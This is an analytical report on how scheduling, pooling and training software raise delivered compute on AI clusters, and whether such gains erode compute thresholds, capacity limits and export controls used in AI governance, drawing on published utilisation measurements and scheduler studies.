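# Could Scheduling and Pooling Software Erode the Compute Thresholds Used in AI Governance?

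## How a stock of chips becomes training compute

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that computers can do or have done. Policymakers use it as a proxy for how capable an AI model might be. Developers train a large model by running enormous quantities of text or images through it and slightly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, at every step to improve its predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which few organisations can afford. Regulators have trouble judging what a model will be able to do before it is built, but they can count chips and arithmetic. The European Union and the United States have therefore both written rules that take effect at a stated amount of compute, and researchers have proposed stricter ones for a future treaty.

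Those chips rarely do as much arithmetic as they could, because they stand idle between jobs, wait for data, or hold a model that no one is querying. Software can recover some of this unused capacity. A scheduler decides which jobs run on which chips and when, virtualisation splits one chip into several virtual chips, and pooling serves many models from a shared set of chips instead of giving each model its own. An owner who installs better software gets more arithmetic out of the same hardware, so a limit on computing power may constrain the owner less than its drafters intended. How much less depends on the steps between owning a chip and training a model with it.

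### Operations, speeds and chip-hours

The basic unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.5 × 7.1 (an example from *Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024). FLOP counts an amount of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Writers often abbreviate the two almost identically, as "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", and the two get confused even in policy documents. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says compute thresholds are often measured in operations per second, then lists thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 that make sense only as totals.

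A chip's peak performance is the highest FLOP/s it can reach according to its maker's specification. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate it for the H100, a data-centre GPU made by their employer, NVIDIA. The chip has 132 processing blocks, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. The product is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or nearly 10^15. The peak doubles with 8-bit numbers, so a peak figure is hard to interpret without its number format.

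Chips don't run at peak speed for long. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only large matrix multiplications, which make up almost all of AI training, on an H100, power and heat management limited the clock to an average of about 1.35 billion cycles per second. That is roughly three-quarters of the maximum, even though the chip didn't have to wait for a network or compete with other jobs.

AI chips are grouped into clusters, in which a fast network lets many chips work on one job. A cluster's capacity over time can be measured in chip-hours, each of which is one chip available for one hour. A developer that uses the same stock of chips for training and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has to divide the chip-hours between them.

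### Delivered compute

The operations that a cluster actually performs on useful work are its delivered compute. Five quantities determine it:

delivered compute = chips × peak performance × time × allocation rate × model FLOP utilisation

Multiplying the number of chips by their peak performance and by time gives a ceiling, the work the chips would do at full speed without a pause. Multiplying that ceiling by the allocation rate and model FLOP utilisation (MFU), both percentages, gives the compute delivered in practice. The European Commission's in-house research body, the Joint Research Centre, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend nearly the same product for estimating how much compute went into a model. They count only the chips in the training run, so the allocation rate drops out. Other writers use the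 term "effective compute", which usually also accounts for better algorithms, whereas delivered compute counts only operations.

The allocation rate is the share of a cluster's chip-hours that jobs hold, whether or not they are computing. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a scheduler that the Chinese equipment maker ZTE built for AI clusters, measures the rate both at a single moment (GPUs held by jobs divided by GPUs in the cluster) and cumulatively, in chip-hours. Calculating training compute from a stock of chips requires the cumulative rate. ZTE starts counting when the scheduler reserves the chips, even if the job is still downloading its software.

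Some of the shortfall from 100% comes from a lack of jobs. Most of the rest comes from fragmentation, where the free chips are too scattered for any waiting job to use. A job that needs four neighbouring GPUs cannot start on four spare GPUs in four different machines, so all four stay idle while the job waits.

A chip can also sit idle while allocated to a job. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a roadmap for sharing research computers, found this gap between allocation and use in every interview with the people who run such systems. One reason it gives is that most facilities charge users for what they reserve rather than what they use, which rewards asking for too much. A system can therefore have a high allocation rate while doing very little computation.

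MFU measures how fully a training run uses the chips allocated to it. It is the number of operations that the model's training requires, divided by the number its chips could have performed at peak in the same time. The numerator is calculated from the model's design, not measured on the chip. In a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, processing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. MFU is therefore about six times the number of parameters, times the tokens processed per second, divided by the chips' combined peak operations per second.

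The numerator of MFU counts only the work the model needs, so it excludes other work the chips do. Training software, for example, often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) follows the usual practice and counts these calculations once. It also divides by the chip's ordinary peak, although NVIDIA quotes a peak twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Dividing by the higher peak would halve every MFU without any change in the training.

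Mistakes in the numerator can be even larger. Pedersen and colleagues examined a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in NVIDIA's fleet. The software had overcounted the operations by assuming that parts of the model were wider than they were, and the correct MFU was 18%.

### Why "GPU utilisation" is something else

The GPU utilisation figure that monitoring tools report is easy to mistake for MFU. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which documents the interface those tools use to read a chip, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) was executing. The sample period is at most a second. A kernel that uses a small part of the chip, or spends most of its time waiting for memory, counts as much as one that keeps every circuit working.

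Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured MFU alongside the monitor's reading in almost 3,000 short training runs on six GPU models. They varied the batch size, the number of examples the chip processes at once, from 1 to 128. MFU rose from about 1% at the smallest batch size to between 28% and 44% at the largest, depending on the chip. The monitor on the one AMD chip read 100% at every batch size. The NVIDIA monitors read 40–55% at a batch size of 1 but levelled off near 90% well before MFU did.

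So the useful arithmetic a chip does can vary by a factor of twenty or more while its utilisation reading stays the same. Enskat and Wiesner tested only single chips. Large training jobs can lose time in other ways, chiefly waiting for other chips, which widens the possible gap. When a software maker reports that its product doubled GPU utilisation, delivered compute may have doubled or barely changed.

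### A worked example

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak performance of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly an H100), provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. At peak it would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400, or about 7.8×10^25 FLOP. Pedersen and colleagues report an MFU of 35–50% as healthy for training. If jobs hold 70% of the chip-hours and reach an MFU of 35%, the cluster delivers a little under a quarter of its peak.

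| Case | Allocation rate | MFU | Delivered compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 100% | 100% | 7.8×10^25 FLOP |
| Starting point | 70% | 35% | 1.9×10^25 FLOP |
| Better allocation | 90% | 35% | 2.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Better MFU | 70% | 45% | 2.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Both | 90% | 45% | 3.1×10^25 FLOP |

Raising allocation by twenty percentage points has the same effect as raising MFU by ten, because each is a proportional increase of about 29%. A point of MFU has a larger effect than a point of allocation because MFU starts lower. Either improvement shortens the time the cluster needs to perform 10^25 FLOP from about 47 days to about 37.

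These totals include all the work the cluster does. Training a single model uses the full 1.9×10^25 FLOP only if it takes every allocated chip-hour, and few clusters run that way.

The chain can be checked against a real model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining Beam, an open-weight language model, for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s. At peak speed, these GPUs would have performed 2.6×10^25 FLOP in that time. Steps that survived into the final model took up 77% of the time, and MFU averaged 18% while the job was running, which leaves about 3.6×10^24 FLOP. The total can also be estimated from the model's design and the amount of training data. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and six times the product of those numbers is 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The two estimates use different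 inputs and agree to within 10%.

Beam also shows that MFU depends on which hours are averaged. Reflection AI gives 21% for steady running and 18% when the slow minutes after each restart are included. The job restarted 103 times, typically losing about an hour each time. The run achieved about 15% of peak over 20.2 days, counting failures and repeated work but excluding 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other things. The 15% figure belongs in the chain, because leaving out hours when a job held its chips but made no progress makes the product too high.

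### Which software moves which factor

Schedulers mainly raise the allocation rate. ZTE's scheduler does not start a distributed training job until all the chips it needs are free, because a job with only some of its chips would have to wait for the rest. Meanwhile, it runs smaller jobs on the idle chips, packing them onto partly full machines so that whole machines stay open for large jobs. Virtualisation and pooling can also raise the allocation rate, by letting several small jobs or rarely used models share chips that each would otherwise hold alone. The scheduler can then give the freed chips to someone else. If nobody is waiting for them, the allocation rate falls, and the owner gains spare capacity but no extra arithmetic.

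Training software affects MFU. It includes compilers that turn a model into chip instructions, libraries that move data between chips while they calculate, and tools that detect broken machines and restart the job. Recovering from failures can matter as much as raw speed. Reflection AI introduced a set of infrastructure fixes together in the final fifth of Beam's pretraining steps, and the share of time spent on lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%.

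*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), by Google engineers, breaks down the efficiency of Google's own AI chips a little differently. It measures the share of time in which a job has all its chips together, the share of that time in which the job makes progress it keeps, and how close the job's code comes to the chip's theoretical speed. These factors affect one another. For example, faster code shortens a job, so it holds its chips for less time, and the first share can fall even though the fleet as a whole has become more productive.

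Scheduling can affect MFU too. Chips in a large training job constantly exchange results, and they do it faster over short network paths. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can cause congestion that slows it by a factor of two to three. In that case the allocation rate stays the same but MFU falls. For most purposes it is still fair to treat schedulers and pooling as affecting allocation and training software as affecting MFU, though a bad scheduler can lower both.

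### The rules at stake

Three kinds of rule depend on some part of this chain. One kind, the training-compute threshold, is based on the total number of operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Capacity limits count installed chips or their peak performance, regardless of how the owner uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a former US executive order from 2023 that came close to this by requiring cloud companies to report clusters that had fast networking and exceeded 10^20 operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists two proposals for an international agreement that go further and would prohibit capacity above a fixed limit, 10^19 FLOP/s in one and 10^20 in the other.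 The cluster in the worked example, at 10^19 FLOP/s, is exactly at the lower limit.

Export controls restrict which chips a company may sell to certain countries. The US controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak performance in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit peak gives the same result.

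When better software raises a cluster's utilization from 24% to 31% of peak, the number of operations it can put into a model in 90 days rises by more than a quarter. The TPP of its chips and its installed capacity of 10^19 FLOP/s don't change.

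## How much computing capacity goes unused

The 24% starting point in that example was an assumption. The real figure matters because it limits how much output software can add. A cluster that delivers half of its peak can at most double its output, while one that delivers a tenth could in theory produce ten times as much. Several groups have published measurements since 2025, but they measured different things. A figure of 20% can mean that chips ran all day at a fifth of their peak speed, or that they sat idle for four-fifths of the day.

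### How fast training jobs run

The broadest MFU figure comes from NVIDIA. Pedersen and colleagues averaged the MFU of training jobs on a group of the company's large internal clusters over two weeks and got about 20%, well below the 35–50% they consider healthy. NVIDIA designs these chips and writes much of the software that runs on them, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the low figure. The average is weak evidence, though, because only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, which left 80% of the GPU-hours unmeasured, and the engineers found that some of the reported figures were badly inflated.

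A smaller sample from the same company looks similar. One research group ran 608 training jobs on H100s in late August and early September 2025, with an average MFU of 25%. MFU did not fall steadily as jobs grew. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, those on 1,536 averaged 12%, and the nine largest, on 5,888, averaged just under 14%. The sample had only 26 users, so the average for each size probably reflects only a few projects, and how well a team tuned its code may matter more than how many chips it used.

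Both averages cover only chips assigned to training jobs. If unassigned chips are included, these clusters delivered an even smaller share of their peak.

Developers also publish MFU for individual runs. The table below draws on Reflection AI's report on Beam and on *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to test whether filtering the training data keeps out dangerous biological knowledge. It also includes two older figures from secondary sources. The range Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 models comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026), and the figure for ByteDance's MegaScale training system comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

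| Training run | Chips | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% steady, 18% overall |
| Beam, later training on long texts (2026) | GB300 | 13.7%, falling to 7.7% for the longest texts |
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models (2025) | 128 H100 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | H100 clusters | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 175-billion-parameter model (2024) | 12,288 | 55% |

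The 56% is probably too high for this comparison because it appears to include recalculated intermediate results, which Reflection AI leaves out for Beam. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens and needed about 15,600 GPU-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 2.3×10^22 FLOP, or 41% of what the chips could have done at peak in that time. The team's software also recalculated intermediate results, which adds about two operations per parameter per token and would bring the figure to about 55%.

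Beam's figures for long texts, by contrast, are too low, because Reflection AI's count omits the operations that compare tokens with one another. These were only about 2% of the total in pretraining, but they grow with the length of the text, so some of the drop to 7.7% may come from omitting them.

Even so, Beam's pretraining MFU is about half of what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 two years earlier. One likely reason is that Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network (about 5% in Beam's case). This saves operations, but the chips have to pass tokens back and forth between the parts. Better-tuned software might close some of the gap. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's training library, in benchmarks on another mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 368 trillion FLOP/s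 per H100, or 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak, and 1,233 trillion per GB300, the chip Beam used, or roughly half of peak.

Those benchmarks are easier than a real run because they spread tokens evenly among the parts of the network. They also use 8-bit arithmetic, and the 37% becomes 19% when measured against the H100's 8-bit peak.

The lowest reported figure for a large developer is xAI's MFU of about 11%, which The Information attributed to a person who had seen an internal memo. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs in spring 2026. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares the 11% with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. Meta's 43% is also the top of the Llama 3.1 range, so it may be an old figure for a single training run, not the whole fleet. All three figures are weak evidence, though NVIDIA found MFU not far above 11% for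 some of its own large jobs.

### Chips that jobs hold without using

MFU during training does not account for chips that a job has reserved but not yet started to use. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. Jobs that lasted at least two hours had no program loaded on their chips for 24% of the time they held them. For another 15%, a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing, with compute and memory activity below 5% for at least five seconds in a row. The chips were classed as active for the remaining 61%, though even light use counted as active if it was above the cut-off.

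In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) profiled a university cluster of 219 older GPUs for a week and found average GPU utilisation of 19.8%. This is a monitor reading, so it indicates a much emptier cluster than NVIDIA's 20% MFU does. They put the usual range for production clusters at 25–52% on this kind of measure.

The largest dataset comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which in 2026 released a log from a cluster that grew from about 111,000 to 155,000 AI chips over roughly six months. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analysed 40 million records from the log, each covering one execution of a job. In 52.7% of them, the job never became ready to run. A job is ready once it has its chips and has downloaded and started its software. In all but one record the machine had enough chips, so a shortage of chips wasn't the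 reason. Zhang and Liao use the term "ineffective occupancy" for cases where a job holds chips on a machine that could run it but never becomes ready to run.

The 52.7% is a share of executions, not of chips or hours, so it doesn't mean that Alibaba wasted half its chips. A job that fails to start may give up its chips within minutes. Nearly 80% of the executions were offline inference, which processes requests in bulk when nobody is waiting for the answer. Only 42% of those became ready, compared with 92% of training executions, which made up 7% of the total.

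Zhang and Liao then tested how much a scheduler could recover. They built a model that predicts whether a job will become ready from nine facts available when the scheduler admits it, such as the type of job, the chip it asks for and how long it expects to run. In a simulated replay of jobs from the log, they admitted the most promising jobs first instead of in order of arrival. The share of the cluster's chips held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6% to 27.2%, averaged over 90 settings. Jobs held about 98.5% of the chips in both cases, so the share held by jobs that did become ready rose from 55% to 71%, a relative gain of 30%. With perfect foresight, the wasted share would have been 18.3%.

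The average result is probably better than the method would achieve in practice. In the simulated settings, jobs requested between 1 and 2.5 times as many chips as the cluster had. The new order cut the wasted share by 2.4 percentage points at the low end of that range and by almost 30 at the high end. In the actual log, jobs requested only 43% of the available chip-hours. On average there was room for every job, though the order of admission would matter at busy times.

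The replay also assumes that a job that failed to start would have failed in any order. Zhang and Liao acknowledge that this may be wrong, because a job can fail when, for example, too many others are starting on the same machine. They say only a live test would show how large the gain is.

### Why chips stand idle or run slowly

Much of the loss comes from people reserving chips they use only occasionally. A common example is the notebook, a web page in which a programmer writes and runs code piece by piece. Notebook services often assign GPUs to a session for as long as it stays open, even though the programmer spends most of that time thinking and typing. In *NotebookOS*, Carver, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three months of notebook sessions at Adobe in 2021. The reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them went unused for the entire session. The data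 are old, and notebooks are an extreme case because three-quarters of the tasks took five minutes or less.

Demand also comes in bursts. In the university cluster that Wang and colleagues profiled, 12 groups each had a fixed monthly quota of chips, and users submitted most of their jobs in the late morning and the afternoon. A group would use up its quota and have to queue while other chips in the cluster sat idle, and few people submitted jobs at night. Jobs that typically ran for under half an hour waited a median of 47 minutes to start. Better software could fix this, since there was enough work available but the quotas kept it off the free chips.

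Fragmentation makes this worse for large jobs. Most machines in Alibaba's cluster have only one or two chips. A job that needs eight chips in one machine can run on 31% of the machines, and a job that needs sixteen can run on 7.5%. Owners also hold chips in reserve on purpose. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for Beam and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important work until a main machine failed. A run on 6,144 GPUs therefore took up racks that held 6,912 GPUs.

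Chips can sit idle while the job assigned to them starts up. Some of the jobs that Lei and colleagues observed left their GPUs idle while they downloaded a large model. Large jobs must also set up communication among all their chips, and *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a measurement of 1,000 seconds for this step on 2,048 GPUs.

They have to do much of this again after every failure, and failures are frequent in large clusters. *FFTrainer* estimates a 91% chance that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs will break down within about three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

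The time lost to an interruption depends on how fast the job recovers. Meta kept more than 90% of its time productive despite failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that watches for faults such as overheating chips, which slow a job down without stopping it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* puts that system's productive time at 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Beam's 77% rises to about 83% excluding the days when Reflection AI used the cluster for other work. Beam typically lost an hour at each restart, mostly regaining speed. It completed its first step after about 10 minutes and took another 34 to reach 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered.

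Chips wait for one another even when nothing breaks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 10–15% as a rule of thumb for the overhead of exchanging results in a job on 64 GPUs. Splitting a model into four consecutive stages, each on its own chips, adds 15–25% idle time while the first chips wait for new work and the last ones wait for input.

Small mistakes can waste more capacity than either. A robotics team at NVIDIA left a debugging option on in a 256-GPU job, which made the chips check every exchange over a slow connection. Turning it off raised the rate of useful arithmetic 2.5-fold. In Beam's case, one routine kept so much of each chip busy that the code for exchanging results couldn't run alongside it. Replacing the routine shortened each training step by 10%.

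Chips also wait for data. Enskat and Wiesner note that MFU falls when a calculation needs more data than a chip's memory can supply in time. Longer waits leave the chip idle. Lei and colleagues found that 48% of the idle spells they recorded in running programs followed a transfer between the GPU and the rest of its machine, and 17% followed traffic to or from network storage.

### How much software could recover

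If a cluster delivers a share *u* of its peak and better software raises this to *v*, its output grows by a factor of *v*/*u*. Because *v* can't exceed 100%, the gain can't exceed 1/*u*. At 20%, NVIDIA's average, the limit is a factor of five.

No cluster can reach that limit, because chips run below their rated speed even in pure matrix multiplication. The best H100 result that O'Brien and colleagues cite is 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of peak. Newer chips may fall further short. Pedersen and colleagues ran a similar test on a GB200, the H100's successor, and measured about 55% of peak using the chip's counters. Training also takes time to exchange results and recover from faults, which software can shorten but not eliminate. Some spare capacity is also useful for replacing broken machines and starting new jobs without a wait.

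The table shows the gain from raising MFU to several levels. The first two are the ends of the range that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy, the third is MegaScale's result, and the last is the physical limit for an H100.

| New MFU | Starting at 11% (xAI, as reported) | Starting at 20% (NVIDIA average) | Starting at 40% (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.2× | 1.75× | none |
| 50% | 4.5× | 2.5× | 1.25× |
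| 55% | 5× | 2.75× | 1.4× |
| 80% | 7.3× | 4× | 2× |

A reasonable estimate is that better software could make training jobs on a typical large cluster run 1.75 to 2.5 times as fast. A developer that already trains at 40% utilization can expect a much smaller speedup, perhaps 25% to 40%. Most of these gains would have to come from training software, not schedulers.

Schedulers and pooling software can recover time when chips have no work. In the academic cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, chips were active for 61% of the time that jobs held them. Filling all the idle time would increase active time by 64%, and filling only the periods when no program was loaded would increase it by about 39%. Gains in allocation and in MFU multiply, so a cluster that gained 39% from allocation and doubled its MFU would deliver 2.8 times as much computation.

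Raising utilisation gives a one-time gain. A developer that goes from 20% to 50% gets 2.5 times as much computation from its chips from then on, but a second 2.5-fold improvement would require an impossible 125% utilisation. If its stock of chips doubles every year, the improvement is worth about 16 months of growth. The developer may also lose some of the gain, because new chips and new model designs need new tuning. This is probably part of the reason why Beam in 2026 ran at half the MFU of Llama 3.1 in 2024.

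## What better job scheduling adds in training clusters

Before a job runs, the user's request goes through admission, queueing, placement and sometimes preemption, which means stopping one job to free chips for another. The number of unassigned chips a scheduler can fill depends on these steps.

### From request to running job

Take a cluster of four machines with eight chips each. Two teams, Red and Blue, share it, and each has a quota of 16 chips. Red's job A runs on machines 1 and 2 and has six hours left. Machines 3 and 4 are empty. Four more jobs arrive in this order:

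| Job | Team | Chips needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Blue | 24, in three whole machines | several days |
| C | Red | 4, in one machine | 10 hours |
| D | Red | 4, in one machine | 10 hours |
| E | Blue | 8, in one machine | 4 hours |

The ZTE scheduler that Zeng and colleagues describe first decides whether to admit a job, checking whether the team has quota left and then whether enough chips are free. Job A already fills Red's quota, so under strict quotas jobs C and D have to wait even though half the cluster is empty. In ZTE's shared mode, Red can borrow chips that Blue isn't using, and the scheduler can stop the borrowing jobs when Blue needs its chips back. Borrowing also lets Blue run job B, which is larger than Blue's quota.

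The difficulty with borrowing chips is returning them in time. Wang and colleagues' scheduler tracks how much of its guaranteed share each team is getting and serves the worst-off team first. It caps a team's borrowed chips at twice its quota. When it has to stop a borrowing job, it tends to choose one with a long time left to run and few past interruptions. It never stops a job that is running within its team's quota.

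B's 24 chips have to exchange results throughout training, so B can't begin with 16. A basic scheduler might still give B the 16 free chips, which would sit idle for six hours until A finished, wasting 96 chip-hours. Gang scheduling prevents this by giving a job all of its chips at once or none, so B waits in the queue without holding any.

But gang scheduling doesn't put the 16 free chips to work. In a strict first-come, first-served queue, C, D and E wait behind B, and the cluster loses the same 96 chip-hours. A looser rule lets small jobs overtake B, but if they keep arriving, three machines may never be empty at once for B to use. Backfill also lets small jobs overtake B, but once B has waited too long, the scheduler stops them and gives B their chips.

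It also matters which machines the scheduler puts small jobs on. Suppose it puts C on machine 3 and D on machine 4. Each machine now has four free chips, and E can't start because it needs eight in one machine. When A finishes, 24 chips are free, as many as B needs, but B keeps waiting because only two machines are empty. Bin-packing avoids this by putting each small job on the fullest machine that has room for it. C and D then share machine 3, E runs on machine 4 and finishes after four hours, and B starts as soon as A ends. The small jobs use 80 of the 96 chip-hours that a strict queue would have wasted.

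If the scheduler has already placed C and D badly, it can still make room for B by stopping one of them. The stopped job loses whatever it has done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Cloud companies sell this arrangement as "spot" capacity. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that spot chips typically cost 60–90% less than ordinary ones, and that the provider can take them back at short notice, often 30 seconds.

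Older research schedulers such as Pollux (2021) and Sia (2023) also changed how many chips a job had while it was running. Developers of large language models usually decide in advance how many chips to use and how to split the model across them, which leaves such schedulers less to adjust.

### ZTE's test on 8,000 chips

Zeng and colleagues tested backfill and packing on a cluster of 8,000 identical GPUs used mainly to train language models. Jobs ranged from 1 to 2,048 GPUs. The cluster's original scheduler ran jobs in strict queue order.

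With backfill, the share of chip-hours allocated to jobs rose by a median of about 3.6%, and waiting times stayed about the same. Letting small jobs overtake larger ones without a time limit also raised allocation, but jobs that needed 1,024 or 2,048 GPUs waited much longer, which is a poor tradeoff for a developer whose most important job is its largest.

In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues switched on a form of bin-packing that also keeps the parts of a job close together. The share of partly full machines fell from an average of 8.5% to under 1%. The share of chip-hours that jobs held rose by a median of about 4.1%, and the share of chips allocated at a given moment by about 4.6%. Average waiting times fell for jobs of every size.

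Zeng and colleagues don't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. The difference is small if the cluster was already busy. A rise of 4.1 points is a relative gain of 4.6% from a starting allocation rate of 90%, and 5.9% from 70%. The fall in fragmentation also suggests a gain of about this size. If each machine has eight chips and the partly full machines are half empty on average, a fragmentation rate of 8.5% leaves about 4% of the cluster's chips stranded.

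The gains from backfill and packing probably add up, at least in part. Fewer than 1% of machines were partly full when the backfill test began, so the 3.6% must have come almost entirely from unblocking the queue. If the two effects are independent, together they raise allocated chip-hours by about 8%. The worked example at the start of this report assumed that allocation would rise from 70% to 90%, a relative gain of 29%. ZTE's software achieved less than a third of that gain on a cluster that resembles a developer's training cluster.

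### Alibaba's test on 10,365 chips

Alibaba had more room for improvement. Duan and colleagues studied a cluster of 10,365 GPUs of four types. Two of these, the A800 and H800, are versions of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 with slower links between GPUs, which NVIDIA made for China after US export restrictions. The eight-GPU machines had much lower allocation rates than the single-GPU machines.

| Chip | Chips per machine | Allocation rate |
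|---|---|---|
| A10 | 1 | 84.6% |
| A100 | 8 | 74.3% |
| H800 | 8 | 68.1% |
| A800 | 8 | 63.0% |

Fragmentation probably explains part of the gap, since it can't strand chips in a machine that has only one. Duan and colleagues also blame swings in demand. Alibaba lent idle chips to spot jobs under fixed quotas, and had to take many of those chips back when ordinary jobs arrived in the late morning. Spot jobs lost their chips in about half of their runs on average, and in up to 94% at the worst times.

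GFS, the scheduler that Duan and colleagues built, first predicts how many GPUs each organisation using the cluster will need for high-priority jobs over the next few hours, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It bases this forecast on past use, the hour, the day of the week and holidays. One organisation's demand, for example, fell by 36% at weekends.

GFS then sets a quota for spot jobs by adding up a high estimate of each organisation's peak demand and subtracting the total from the cluster's capacity. In the four-machine cluster, if Red is unlikely to need more than 14 chips in the next hour and Blue is unlikely to need more than 10, GFS could lend up to 8 of the 32 chips to spot jobs. It revises the quota every five minutes, lowering it if too many spot jobs have lost their chips and raising it if few have but other spot jobs are waiting more than an hour.

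The last part handles placement and preemption. GFS packs jobs onto nearly full machines and tries to keep high-priority jobs and spot jobs apart. If a high-priority job finds no room, GFS chooses which spot jobs to stop based partly on how much work would be lost, which is the number of chips multiplied by the time since the last checkpoint. Stopping an eight-chip job half an hour after its last checkpoint loses 4 chip-hours, while stopping a four-chip job two hours after its last checkpoint loses 8.

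Duan and colleagues compared allocation in January 2024, before Alibaba introduced GFS, with allocation in October 2024. It rose by 14.5% overall, and by 22.8% for the A800, 14.0% for the A100 and 6.9% for the A10.

These figures need care because the paper's numbers conflict. Duan and colleagues report that the A10 reached 98.7% after the 6.9% gain, so it must have started at about 92%, not the 84.6% in the table. They also date both the table and the post-GFS results to October 2024, which can't be right if both describe the same chips. They don't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the A800 started at 63% and gained 22.8 percentage points, its relative gain would be 36%.

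The comparison also spans nine months and has no control group. Demand for AI chips may have grown in that time, and more waiting jobs would have raised allocation without any change in software. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying jobs from spring 2024 on a simulated cluster of 2,296 A100s under GFS and four other schedulers. Spot jobs finished about 14% sooner under GFS than under the best of the others. High-priority jobs, which include language-model training, waited less than half a minute on average instead of more than a minute. They finished only about 0.5% sooner, because most ran for hours and GFS didn't make them run faster.

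Duan and colleagues note that GFS aims to raise allocation, not utilisation. If the extra jobs have a lower MFU than the existing ones, a 14.5% rise in allocation adds less than 14.5% to delivered compute. But the allocation rate also counts chips doing work that is later discarded. After Alibaba introduced GFS, spot jobs lost their chips in fewer than 10% of runs, which added useful work that the allocation rate doesn't show.

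### Simulations and small clusters

Some simulations show larger gains. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) simulated 1,000 invented jobs on 64 GPUs. Simple rules, such as first come, first served or smallest job first, kept 45–67% of the GPUs busy. Three new schedulers that weigh several goals at once, such as short waits and good packing, reached 75%, 76% and 78%.

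The best of the three works partly by favouring small jobs. It divides a job's priority by one plus a quarter of its chip count, so a 32-chip job starts with about a seventh of the priority of a one-chip job of the same length. A long wait can at most double a job's priority. Only 5% of the simulated jobs needed 16 or more chips. In a cluster that exists to train one very large model, the same rule would delay the most important job.

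Wang and colleagues replayed real jobs in a simulation and found that changing the order of jobs hardly affects utilisation. Four schedulers that gave each job its own chips all reached a GPU utilisation of 39–40%, although the best of them cut the average wait from more than 14 hours to under an hour. Among schedulers that could also put two jobs on one chip, the best existing one reached 55% and Wang and colleagues' own reached 71%. These figures come from monitoring tools, so they overstate how much arithmetic the chips do. Wang and colleagues also note that long training jobs benefit less than short ones because they spend most of their time running rather than waiting.

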